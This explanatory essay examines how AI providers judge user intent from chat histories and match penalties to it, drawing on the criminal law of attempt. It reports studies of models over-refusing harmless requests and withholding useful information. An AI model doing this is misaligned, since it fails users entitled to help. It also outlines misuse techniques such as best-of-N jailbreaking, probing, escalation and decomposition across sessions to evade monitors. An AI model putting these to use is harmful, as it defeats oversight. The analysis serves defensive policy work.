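# Inferring intent from a user's interaction history and matching penalties for AI misuse to it

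## What providers can see and what they can do about misuse

A provider is a company that runs an AI model and offers access to it through accounts. Examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Microsoft. They all forbid certain uses that could harm other people, and misuse is any use that breaks these rules. Providers look for misuse in interaction histories, which are records of a user's requests, the model's replies and the actions taken, within one conversation or across many. These histories are also the main evidence of what a user intends, and that intent heavily influences whether the provider issues a warning, bans the user permanently or reports them to the police.

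Suppose a user asks a model how to get past the login page of a home router. The model gives a refusal, which is a reply that declines all or part of a request. The user asks again, this time about how security testers do it, and the model refuses again. The user then asks how such weaknesses work in general, and the model gives a general answer. Finally, the user names a particular router and asks which tool to run against it and with what settings. The provider has to judge what the user intends and what, if anything, to do about it. All four messages could have come from someone who has lost the password to their own router, a student, or someone who wants to read the neighbours' traffic.

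### Who reads the history, and how long it lasts

Monitors, which are systems separate from the model, read interactions first and score them for misuse. Many monitors are classifiers, AI models, often small ones, that sort text into categories. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for one kind of harm, over trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). *Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal material. When a monitor finds something, it marks the interaction or the account with a flag, which means only that misuse is possible.

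After automated systems flag text, trained staff at OpenAI read it along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because the systems can pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The staff may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study. At Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its cloud service, AI models first review a sample of the suspicious prompts by default, and employees join in where necessary. Those employees can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and they confirm or correct the AI models' finding.

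Human review can clear a false positive, which is a flag or penalty on a user who wasn't misusing the model. It does much less about misuse that no monitor noticed, because almost nobody reads those conversations. However, Anthropic also employs investigators to look for patterns its detection has missed.

How much history a provider can review depends on the account. When a consumer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days, according to the company's *How long do you store my data?*. If its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It may therefore hold a score for years after deleting the conversation, and a reviewer who doubted the score couldn't check it against the text.

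Business customers have often paid for arrangements under which the provider keeps none of their data. Anthropic ended this for its strongest models on 9 June 2026 and began to hold their prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. Customers objected, and the company announced a different system on 1 September, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic describes the plan in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's monitors analyse a rolling window of it. The flags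 go to the customer's own reviewers, so the user's employer would be the one judging intent.

### Why one message rarely settles intent

Many requests can be read as either innocent or harmful. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the flaws or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Biology has the same difficulty. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) recounts that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Skilled misusers exploit this ambiguity by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so even an innocent-looking message is weak evidence of innocence.

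A user's messages can reveal more together than any one of them does alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on difficult conversations about violence and self-harm, in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent but the whole conversation can.

Rephrasing is asking for the same thing in other words after a refusal, as the router user did twice. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats close similarity among rejected prompts as a strong sign that someone is trying to get round the model's limits. But ordinary users rephrase too, sometimes on the provider's advice. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests that a user whose allowed request fails should try again with a narrower scope and less detail. A monitor that only counted near-duplicates would flag people who followed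 this advice. It helps to separate rephrasing from clarification, in which the user adds something new about why they want the request fulfilled. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) makes this distinction when testing whether models become helpful once a user explains a harmless purpose.

Probing is sending varied requests to find the model's limits. The prober may care more about which requests get through than about any one answer. Best-of-N jailbreaking is close to an automated form of probing.

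Escalation is a series of requests that become more specific, more practical or more dangerous. The router user's last message escalates from the general question before it by naming a device and asking for settings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* has a similar example, in which a user asks a company's travel assistant for a hypothetical phishing email "for security testing", is refused several times, and gradually steers the model towards malicious content.

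Decomposition is splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. It defeats a monitor that reads one conversation at a time, because no single conversation contains the goal. *Magnet* (2026) found that slow decomposition across sessions worked in several domains and on several families of models. It recommends tracking what a user has gotten the model to produce over time, regardless of intent. That seems right for deciding when to stop helping, because the parts of a weapon are dangerous whoever collects them. It is less useful for choosing a penalty, since a person can gather the same parts without intending to combine them.

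A user's history can also lead to wrong judgments about intent. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) collects users' reports of assistants that judged a new request by old conversations. In one, a student said that an assistant refused a request on safety grounds in an established account but gave detailed help with the same request in a signed-out session. A single comparison cannot show that the history caused the refusal, but it illustrates how a false positive looks to a user, who cannot see the reason for it.

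### What a provider can do

Providers have seven main responses to suspected misuse:

- In a refusal, the model declines all or part of one request, and the account carries on as before.
- With a warning, the provider tells the user that their activity may have broken a rule.
- A feature limit removes or tightens one function and leaves the rest of the account working.
- Rerouting sends the user's requests to a less capable model instead of cutting off access.
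- A suspension shuts the user out for a time.
- A ban closes the account permanently.
- In a referral, the provider passes information about the user to the police or another authority.

Providers now have several ways to restrict an account without closing it. In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic says that when it prepared a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it built in an option to disable the tool for accounts with signs of misuse. According to *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic may also apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the rules and remove them after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Users subject to the filters or the broader refusals keep their accounts and may notice only that the model has become more cautious.

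A provider can reroute a request without judging the user. When a classifier detects a restricted biology request to Anthropic's model Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. At launch, Anthropic rerouted almost all biology queries to Fable 5. It expected many false positives and accepted them because it thought one serious misuse could be catastrophic. A provider could hardly have defended so many false positives if the penalty had been a ban. An update in August 2026 cut rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests.

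A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty later. A flag or a refusal is not yet a strike. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that meeting a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's help page says the same about its notices of extra safety checks. By that standard, the router user has no strikes after two refusals. Flags can still have effects before anyone confirms them. An earlier version of OpenAI's page warned that extra checks could depend on recent account activity, and listed a notice about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

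### The account is not always the person

A provider infers a person's intent from an account's history and applies any penalty to that account. A consumer account usually has one user, but a developer key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model, may carry requests from thousands of strangers who use the developer's product. A whole workforce may use a company account. A thief with stolen credentials can also fill an innocent customer's history with misuse, a problem Anthropic has seen among its business customers.

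A penalty can therefore affect people who did nothing wrong. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. Developers can avoid this by attaching a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to every request, so that OpenAI can block one person without affecting the others. But OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which is harsh given that the system makes mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may sometimes flag legitimate cybersecurity work. In this area, it suspends an identified user only after human review and warnings, but without identifiers the whole organisation may temporarily lose access.

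Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to developers on violations across the whole account, and a member in good standing can find their organisation on hold. Microsoft gives business customers a tool that scores each of their users for abuse from 0 to 1 and shows how the score changes over time.

### What a penalty is for

A provider can have four different purposes in penalising a user, and they call for different things.

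A provider may want to inform a user who did not know the rule. A warning that gives a reason is enough for that, and the provider does not need to prove bad intent before sending it. For some violations, OpenAI gives the user a chance to correct the problem before it considers closing the account.

Deterrence is preventing violations through fear of a penalty. The same warning can also deter users, since OpenAI adds that continued violations may lead to permanent account closure. The threat works only on users who expect the provider to catch them and who have something to lose. Someone who opened a free account that morning has very little to lose. A user of Google's models may have much more, because under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the person's whole Google account.

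A provider may instead want to make further misuse impossible, whatever the user fears or understands. Closing one account seldom achieves this, so OpenAI may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. But these measures only restrict access to OpenAI's own services. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that many providers would soon offer models with strong hacking abilities, including some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

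Lastly, a penalty can express blame. OpenAI describes bans for violence as "making clear they have crossed a line", which judges the conduct as well as stopping it. Blame is the purpose that depends most on intent. Banning a confused user prevents little and also accuses them of something they did not do.

In the router case these purposes conflict. A short explanation of what the model will and will not help with solves the problem if the user has lost a password, but it may teach someone who breaks into networks how to word the next attempt. A feature limit or rerouting would reduce the danger in both cases with modest inconvenience to the honest user, and would imply very little about guilt.

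### Why a provider is not a court

Criminal law is an obvious guide for providers because it has long judged intent from conduct and matched penalties to it. But a provider enforces a contract that the user accepted in exchange for a service and does not act as a state, which affects how much of criminal law it can apply.

The most visible difference between a criminal court and a provider is how sure each must be before acting. A criminal court in England or the United States convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects a violation. One justification for the lower standard is that a provider cannot imprison anyone, and the worst it can do on its own authority is stop serving them. It can also refuse a dangerous request immediately, when waiting for proof would mean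 answering it.

The provider also lacks most of what makes a court's verdict trustworthy. It writes the rules, runs the monitors, decides the case and hears the appeal without an independent judge, and the user may never see the evidence. The rules can also differ between customers. Anthropic, for example, may agree separate use restrictions with certain governmental customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. A contract can properly allow all this, within the limits of consumer and data-protection law, but it is a reason to be careful about using suspicion as a standard. Suspicion is enough to justify a refusal or an extra check, which take an honest user a few minutes, but it is weak grounds for permanently banning a company whose product runs on the model.

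Criminal law is more useful to a provider as a source of questions than as a source of thresholds. Courts and legislators have long argued about which acts show a settled purpose and how much an earlier offence should count against someone. A provider faces both questions with every flagged account, but it need not adopt criminal law's standard of proof or scale of punishment.

Some providers refer cases to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material it detects. A private company's reading of a chat can therefore start a criminal investigation, and the user may face penalties much more serious than losing an account.

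## What must be shown: lessons from the law of attempt

In criminal law, an attempt is the offence of trying to commit a crime without completing it. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the crime and did enough towards committing it. Providers have a similar problem with most flagged accounts, because they usually see a request long before anyone is harmed.

Intent has a fairly strict meaning in the law of attempt. Gross carelessness can be enough for manslaughter, but not for an attempt. A user who asks which cleaning products react with each other, without considering who might breathe the fumes, is not attempting to poison anyone. Judges mostly agree on this, but they have argued since the 1850s about how much a person must also have done to be guilty of an attempt.

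### How far a person must go

In the English case *R v Eagleton* (1855), a baker under contract to feed the poor of a parish supplied underweight loaves and handed in the tickets that entitled him to payment. The judges upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences, since he had nothing left to do but wait for the money. Under the last-act test that grew out of this case, a person has attempted a crime only once they have done everything they themselves need to do. The test is easy to apply, but under it police who found a gunman taking aim could not arrest him for attempted murder until he fired.

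In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals applied what lawyers call the dangerous-proximity test, which looks at how close the defendant came to committing the crime. Four men, two of them armed, drove around looking for a man they expected to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200, and police arrested them before they found him. The court had "no doubt" that Rizzo intended a robbery, but it reversed his conviction because the men could not have come dangerously close to robbing someone they had not found.

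Sir John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, was more concerned with whether an act was ambiguous than with how close it came to the completed crime. He held in *R v Barker* (1924) that an act is a criminal attempt only if the act itself shows the criminal purpose. Buying matches to burn a haystack is not attempted arson, since people buy matches for many reasons, but taking them to the haystack and lighting one is. Under this unequivocal-act test, a confession cannot turn an innocent-looking act into an attempt. The test's weakness is that few acts are truly unequivocal, since even someone who lights a match beside a haystack may only want to smoke.

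Under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which applies in England and Wales, an attempt requires both intent and an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. The Court of Appeal explained in *Regina v Gulliver (orse Gullefer / Gullerfer)* (1990) that this need not be the defendant's last act towards the offence, and that an attempt begins when the defendant "embarks on the crime proper". English judges have sometimes placed the start of an attempt late. A teacher saw Gary Geddes in the boys' toilets of a school where he had no right to be. His rucksack held a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape, but he had not approached any pupil. According to the summary in LCCSA's *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), the court found this insufficient to support a charge of attempted false imprisonment.

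The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, allows conviction at an earlier stage. Its text, which Open Casebook reproduces in *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, requires a "substantial step" in a planned course of conduct, and the step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. Examples include lying in wait, scouting the place, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime. Rizzo would probably have been guilty under the Code, since its examples include searching for the intended victim, and so would Geddes. The treatise chapter *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that someone who acts purposefully towards a crime is dangerous enough to justify intervention even when the crime is some way off. The corroboration requirement is meant to protect innocent people from this broader liability.

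It is harder to decide whether a clear statement of intent can make up for a minor act. Another chapter of the treatise, *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, describes courts as accepting more remote acts when the proof of intent is stronger or the threatened crime is more serious. In *Johnston v R* (2016), quoted in a textbook update from Oxford University Press (2018), New Zealand judges limited this approach. A known plan helps a court classify an act, but a merely preparatory act stays preparatory however clear the intent. The same limit suits providers. An explicit statement of purpose should change how a reviewer reads the requests around it, but it cannot replace a request that the user never made.

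### The same chat history under each test

Suppose the router user from the previous section, who named a router and asked for a tool and its settings, now writes that the router belongs to a neighbour whose traffic they want to read. They paste in a scan of nearby wireless networks and pick out the neighbour's. The next day they paste an error message the tool produced while trying passwords on the router's login page, and ask how to fix it. The crime considered here is intercepting the neighbour's traffic, although trying the passwords may already be a separate computer crime.

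| Test | What the user must have done | When the router user meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | Everything that depends on them | Not yet, because they have not started to capture traffic |
| Dangerous proximity | Come so close that the crime would probably follow if nobody interrupted | Probably when the tool is trying passwords |
| Unequivocal act | Something that shows the purpose without any admission | Perhaps never, because people test their own routers in the same way |
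| More than merely preparatory | Begun the crime itself | Probably when the tool is trying passwords |
| Substantial step | Something that strongly corroborates the purpose | When they scan for the neighbour's network, having said why |

Neither the original four messages nor the admission on its own meets any of the tests. The disagreement is over the scan. It resembles the Code's example of scouting the place of the intended crime, but Geddes had gone further than scouting and an English court still quashed his conviction.

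Salmond's test is awkward to apply to chats because nearly everything a user does there is words. "It's my neighbour's router" is an admission, which Salmond would have ignored. A request for settings is closer to an act. A reviewer can separate the two by reading the history without the admissions. If nothing suspicious is left, the case depends entirely on whether the reviewer understood one sentence correctly, and that sentence may have been a joke.

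The substantial-step test is the most useful of the five for a provider, because a reviewer can look for corroboration in a written record. Proximity depends on facts outside the chat that the provider cannot check, such as whether the neighbour's router is switched on.

### Two things a user can be attempting

Once the router user sends the message asking for the settings, they have done everything they can to get that help, so the attempt to obtain it is complete even under the last-act test. But the same message may be only early preparation for intercepting anyone's traffic. A reviewer who does not separate the two can easily record an "attempted attack" when the history is evidence only of an attempt to get help.

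Courts separate asking from doing in much the same way. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *State v. Reeves* (1996) cites earlier decisions holding that soliciting a crime is not an attempt to commit it. The court found a substantial step because the two twelve-year-old girls in the case had done more than agree to poison their teacher. One of them had brought rat poison to school.

The usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly forbid using the service for listed purposes. A user breaks such a rule by seeking help for a forbidden purpose, whatever happens afterwards, so the provider is penalising the attempt to obtain help. The provider must show the user's purpose, unless it forbids the content itself for any purpose, but it does not need to show that harm was close. The closeness of the harm matters later, when the provider sets the penalty and considers a referral.

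The distinction largely disappears when the model can act. If a user tells an AI agent with network access to break into the neighbour's router and record the traffic, the user has nothing left to do. The Code lists soliciting an "innocent agent" to carry out part of a crime as a possible substantial step. A court might call the AI a tool instead, but the user would be in the same position. Other things being equal, a provider should treat an instruction to do something harmful as stronger evidence than a request for information about it.

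### Why a failed attempt deserves punishment

The tests differ partly because people disagree about why the state should punish someone who failed. Judge Richard Posner's practical answer in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gladish* (2008) was that criminal law aims to remove dangerous people from society before they do harm, and that the substantial step shows the person is dangerous. This is a good reason for a provider to restrict an account, but it helps less in judging blame, because a person can be dangerous without being very blameworthy.

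The philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues in *Attempts* (2010) that if the state may punish an act, it may also punish trying to do it. Someone who shoots at a person and misses has responded to the reasons against killing just as badly as someone who hits. On his account, people try to commit a crime when their intention commits them to every element of it and that commitment guides what they do. Outward conduct matters largely as evidence that they were trying.

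In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), R. A. Duff treats an attempt as an attack on something the law protects, such as a life or a home, and says it wrongs its victim even if it fails. On his view, someone who is still preparing has attacked no one, and the state should treat them as a responsible person who may still decide not to go ahead. When Duff later criticized Yaffe's theory, he mainly questioned whether it was a sound basis for criminal liability, rather than whether it described trying correctly.

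Yaffe and Duff would probably disagree about the router user's scan. If the evidence of commitment is good enough, Yaffe has little reason to wait for the password attack, but Duff does, because the neighbour has suffered nothing until then. A provider can draw on both views. It can refuse further help and restrict the account at the scan, since neither step requires it to say that the user has attacked anyone. If it bans the user for seeking help with interception, it should give that as the reason and not claim that the user carried out an attack.

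### When the attempt could not have succeeded

Many attempts at misuse could never have worked, because the model refuses or gives wrong instructions, or because the user has misunderstood the technology. Criminal courts call this problem impossibility.

The House of Lords once held that nobody could be guilty of attempting the impossible. According to EncycloReader, Parliament reversed that decision in the 1981 Act. Courts now judge defendants on the facts as they believed them to be. In the leading case, *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the defendant thought he was handling illegal drugs, but tests showed that the packets held a harmless vegetable material. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempt, overruling its own decision from the year before. The Model Penal Code reaches the same result because its definition of attempt depends on the circumstances "as he believes them to be".

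A refusal therefore does not excuse the user. Someone who asks for help with an attack and is refused has made the same attempt as someone whose request the model answered, and a provider that penalised only successful requests would be basing punishment on its own model's mistakes. A wrong answer, such as invented settings that do nothing, does not excuse the user either, because their purpose is unchanged. But the danger is smaller, and the provider may have less need to act quickly.

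The rules on impossible attempts apply only after someone has proved intent. They mean that failure is no defence, but an AI's refusal of a request is still not evidence that the user meant harm.

A user's beliefs can also clear them. A person who wrongly thinks a lawful act is a crime has not attempted a crime, because the crime they have in mind does not exist. Users often make a similar mistake with AI models, wording a permitted question evasively because they expect a refusal. The evasive wording shows that they think they are breaking a rule, not that they have broken one. The Model Penal Code also lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge when the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant is a danger to the public. A reviewer could sensibly do the same when a user asks for a spell to kill their boss.

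### When the user stops

The Model Penal Code allows a defence to people who give up their crime, but only if their change of heart is voluntary and complete. It is not voluntary if they stopped, even in part, because something new made the crime harder or getting caught more likely. It is not complete if they only postponed the crime or moved on to a similar target.

A user who stops after a refusal would usually fail this test, because the refusal made their task harder and the Code excludes that kind of reason for stopping. The provider also cannot know whether they stopped, since a user who stops using one service may have moved to another or downloaded a model.

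Even so, stopping should count as evidence of what the user originally intended. England has no separate defence of abandonment, but its judges have acquitted people who stopped early by finding that their acts did not amount to an attempt. A student handout from Exam Papers Practice describes a man whom police arrested near a post office with a gun and a demand note. He said he had already changed his mind about robbing it. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because he had not entered the post office.

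Crimeline's *Sadeer [2018] EWCA Crim 3000* (2018) reports a case closer to a chat with an AI model. A man asked a woman for a sexual act, she said no, and he did not pursue it. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted rape because the context was "entirely equivocal" and did not show that he meant to go ahead without her consent. A model's refusal has nothing to do with consent, so the comparison is limited. But in both settings, someone who asks once and accepts the answer has not shown that they would have continued regardless.

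For most requests, then, a user who stops at the first refusal should receive no penalty, because the history does not establish a settled purpose. If the purpose was already plain, for example because the user named a victim and said what they wanted to do, stopping does not erase it but may still justify a lighter response. If a user stops and later explains that they had forgotten their own router's password, the reviewer has better evidence of their purpose than stopping alone provides.

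### Fantasy, talk and prejudice

The worst mistakes in this area come from reading too much into what someone said or did.

Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, chatted online about kidnapping, cooking and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found the chats and reported them to federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the Second Circuit upheld the acquittal in *United States v. Valle* (2015). Conspiracy requires an agreement and attempt does not, but both require real intent, which the prosecution had to prove from Valle's chats.

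Investigators had concluded that Valle was sharing fantasies with 21 of his 24 correspondents and planning real crimes with the other three. The lead agent said that the real chats contained dates, names and details of the kind needed for a crime, but the fantasy chats contained them too. In both groups, Valle haggled over fees, claimed to have watched the women, and described equipment he did not own. In the supposedly real chats, he had agreed to kidnap three women in three distant places on the same day. The dates passed and nobody mentioned them. When one correspondent asked for a woman's address, Valle claimed not to be sure of it.

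The prosecution also relied on internet searches, including one on how to chloroform someone, and on a lunch two days later with one of the women, to which Valle had brought his wife and baby. The court accepted that searches can be relevant evidence of intent, but held that Valle's showed interest and did not prove a plan. The case was difficult, since one judge dissented and a jury had reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

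Reviewers at a provider can easily make the investigators' mistake, because a monitor shows them the most alarming conversations first. They should compare those with the rest of the account. If the user has written thirty violent stories with dates and place names in them, the reviewer can infer very little from dates and place names in the next one. Accurate private details about a real person are stronger evidence, and so are purchases or a return to the plan when the date arrives. The provider can still prohibit such chats about real women under a content rule, which it could enforce without claiming that the user was planning a kidnapping.

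In *Gladish*, a 35-year-old man had sexual conversations in a chat room with a government agent posing as a 14-year-old girl. He discussed travelling to meet her, but they made no arrangements. A jury convicted him of attempting to entice a minor, and the Seventh Circuit ordered an acquittal on that charge. Posner wrote that the step requirement separates real threats from people who are "all hot air". Agreeing a time and place or buying a train ticket would have been enough. Gladish's conviction for sending the supposed girl an obscene video stood, with a ten-year sentence, because sending it was itself the crime.

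The same court later showed that talk can sometimes be enough for an attempt conviction. ISBA's *U.S. v. Chambers* (2011) summarises a case in which the defendant never travelled but spent 14 months talking online with a supposed minor. The court upheld the conviction because a jury could conclude that he meant to meet her and was doing more than talking about sex. Persuading a child, unlike burglary, is done largely with words, so words can be steps towards it. A provider should therefore ask what the harm in question requires before deciding how much a conversation proves. Messages drafted to win a particular child's trust, or to defraud a particular pensioner, are already part of the crime.

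The Alabama case *McQuirter v. State* (1953) is a different kind of warning, because the appeal court ruled that jurors could consider the defendant's race and the woman's in deciding what he intended. McQuirter, a Black man, got out of a parked truck as a white woman passed with three children, walked the same way, and later stood at a street corner for about half an hour. He said he had been looking for a friend. Police officers testified that he had confessed to planning a rape, which he denied. The jury convicted him of attempted assault with intent to rape, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. An Open Casebook note calls this use of race "grossly improper and prejudicial" and traces the precedents for it back to the time of slavery.

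McQuirter's conduct that evening was ordinary, and prejudice led others to see criminal intent in it. A reviewer could make the same mistake about a question on fertiliser from a user who writes in Arabic, or a question on school timetables from a man who mentions living alone. One safeguard is to imagine the same messages from a different sort of user and see whether they still look suspicious. Like McQuirter's disputed confession, an AI model's summary of a conversation is a secondhand account of what someone said, so a reviewer who has read only the summary should go back to the user's own words.

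### Chatbot logs in court, 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have begun to use chatbot histories the way they used Valle's emails. *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (IBTimes UK, August 2026) reported that US cases were citing these histories more often, and that they lack the legal privilege that protects conversations with a lawyer.

The case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida, is the closest to the problem a provider faces, because OpenAI reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that he began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and that his messages soon turned to rape, murder and suicide. He wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. An officer who read two months of his messages judged that they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The file left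 out ChatGPT's replies, so the officer could not see whether the model had discouraged him or played along.

Zhou also told ChatGPT he had bought guns. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer later said he owned none. If the lawyer was right, Zhou had made up the most alarming corroboration in the log. But he was also pestering the woman from app-generated phone numbers, and she had kept screenshots of his threats. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, but not with attempted murder. He pleaded guilty to all three charges in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide whether the chats were a plan or a fantasy.

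Federal prosecutors tried Jonathan Rinderknecht twice before a jury for starting the blaze that became the deadly Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025. Their complaint cited a picture of people fleeing a burning forest that he had asked ChatGPT to make months earlier, and a question he asked it on the night of the first fire, about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start one. The picture is weak evidence, since many people ask for pictures of disasters. The question could have come from an arsonist preparing an excuse or just as easily from a frightened smoker. The first trial ended in June 2026 without a verdict, with ten jurors in favour of acquittal, as AP reported in *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026). A second jury convicted him in November, according to CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case* (2026). Juries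 do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much the chats influenced either one.

Chats carry more weight when there is other evidence of the act. In October 2026 a grand jury in North Carolina indicted Cheryl Gates for attempting to murder her husband by contaminating food, according to 24 Канал's *Чоловік показав ChatGPT своїй дружині* (2026). Her husband, James Gates, is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT helped her plan it, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). If the prosecution can prove the poisoning, chats about poison would help show that it was deliberate. In a Massachusetts case about killings within a teenager's family, prosecutors may use his murder "fantasies" in a similar way, according to IBTimes UK's *Could ChatGPT Chats Become Court Evidence?* (2026). A provider is in a much weaker position because it usually has the chats and no other evidence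 of an act.

The timing of a user's messages also matters. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reported that Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, asked ChatGPT for advice after damaging 17 vehicles. He pleaded guilty and received probation. His chats amounted to an admission and showed he was worried about being caught, but they did not show what he had intended beforehand.

### What a finding should state

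Before a provider penalises a user for what they intended, the reviewer should write down:

- the rule that the user broke, and the message or action that broke it;
- whether the user was seeking help for a forbidden purpose or had also begun to cause harm outside the chat;
- the user's own words that show the purpose, next to the model's replies;
- any conduct that corroborates those words, or a plain statement that there is none;
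- the most plausible innocent explanation, including fiction and fantasy, and the evidence against it;
- whether the user stopped, and what had happened just before;
- whether the finding relies on an earlier violation, and for what.

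## What probing, rephrasing and escalation reveal about a user

Before a provider penalises a user for their intent, it needs evidence from their conduct that supports its interpretation of what they wrote. In a chat history, most of this evidence comes after the model has refused a request or given a disappointing answer. The user may then rephrase, probe or escalate, and people do all three for both innocent and harmful reasons.

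Three invented users illustrate the difficulty.

A security student asks how attackers take over other people's logged-in accounts on a shared wireless network, and the model refuses. The student explains that this is for a course, pastes in the assignment, and asks how to demonstrate the attack between two practice machines.

A novelist is writing about a poisoning in the 1920s. They ask how poisoners of the period got caught, then which symptoms a country doctor might mistake for illness, and finally how much of a particular poison would kill a 70-kilo man.

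Suppose a fraudster wants to collect bank passwords with fake emails. One day they ask an AI model for a friendly message reminding customers to confirm their details. Two days later, in a new conversation, they ask for a web page with a login form, and the following week for a program that sends a personalised message to everyone on a list. The model doesn't refuse any of these requests, none of which mentions fraud.

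Only the fraudster means harm, and the fraudster's requests look the most ordinary.

### Rephrasing

After a refusal, a misuser may reword the request to hide whatever made the model refuse, but an innocent user may also reword it because the model misunderstood. Recent models still misunderstand fairly often. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in three older sets of harmless requests, but between 15.2% and 45.2% in a newer set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious.

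Most rewording has nothing to do with refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and treated rephrasing as an ordinary sign that an answer had disappointed the user. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies they sampled. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports a reformulation rate of 44.4% among chat users of a creative assistant, who mostly wanted to change something the tool had made ("make it bluer"). A provider that counts reworded requests without checking what came before them will mostly find users who wanted a better result.

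The student's second message is a clarification and not a rephrasing, because it adds a reason, an assignment and a narrower request. *Useless but Safe?* measures how much such additions matter. Its benchmark, CarryOnBench, consists of 398 requests that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose based on a situation that human annotators had judged safe. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and it turns out that they are taking a marketing course. The researchers then had an AI model play these users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models. Each conversation followed a script that combined some of seven kinds of follow-up:

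| Follow-up | What the simulated user does | Effect on useful information in the reply, against the model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Explains the harmless purpose without repeating the question | +16.4 points |
| Re-asking | Asks again with the purpose built into the question | +14.9 points |
| Context switching | Asks a related question that serves the same purpose | +8.6 points |
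| Pushback | Objects to the reply and adds nothing | −7.1 points (together with rephrasing) |
| Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words, without context | −7.1 points (together with pushback) |
| Delaying | Says something like "let me think" | −14.9 points |
| Backchannel | Says something like "I see" | −16.1 points |

The researchers scored the replies against checklists of the harmless information each user needed, with 18 items on average. The models' first replies covered only 10.5 to 37.6% of this information. When the user gave the purpose at the start, a single reply covered 25.1 to 72.1%, so the models could often have provided information that they withheld. Conversations in which the user clarified at least once reached 37.0 to 75.2%. Part of that gain came from having more replies, because conversations without any clarification also improved, to between 15.3 and 49.6%.

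These results make rephrasing weak evidence of bad intent. An innocent user whose first reply covers a tenth or a third of what they need has good reason to ask again. They may not realise that an explanation would work better than new wording. If they only reword the request, they will probably get another poor answer and try a third time, leaving a string of near-identical requests in their history, much like a misuser's.

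CarryOnBench cannot show how often real people who rephrase are innocent. Its simulated users were all innocent by design, with no misusers for comparison, and the researchers decided in advance how often each would rephrase. The simulated messages were also only roughly lifelike. Most annotators found 82.1% of them natural, but the annotators agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance.

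### What real users do after a refusal

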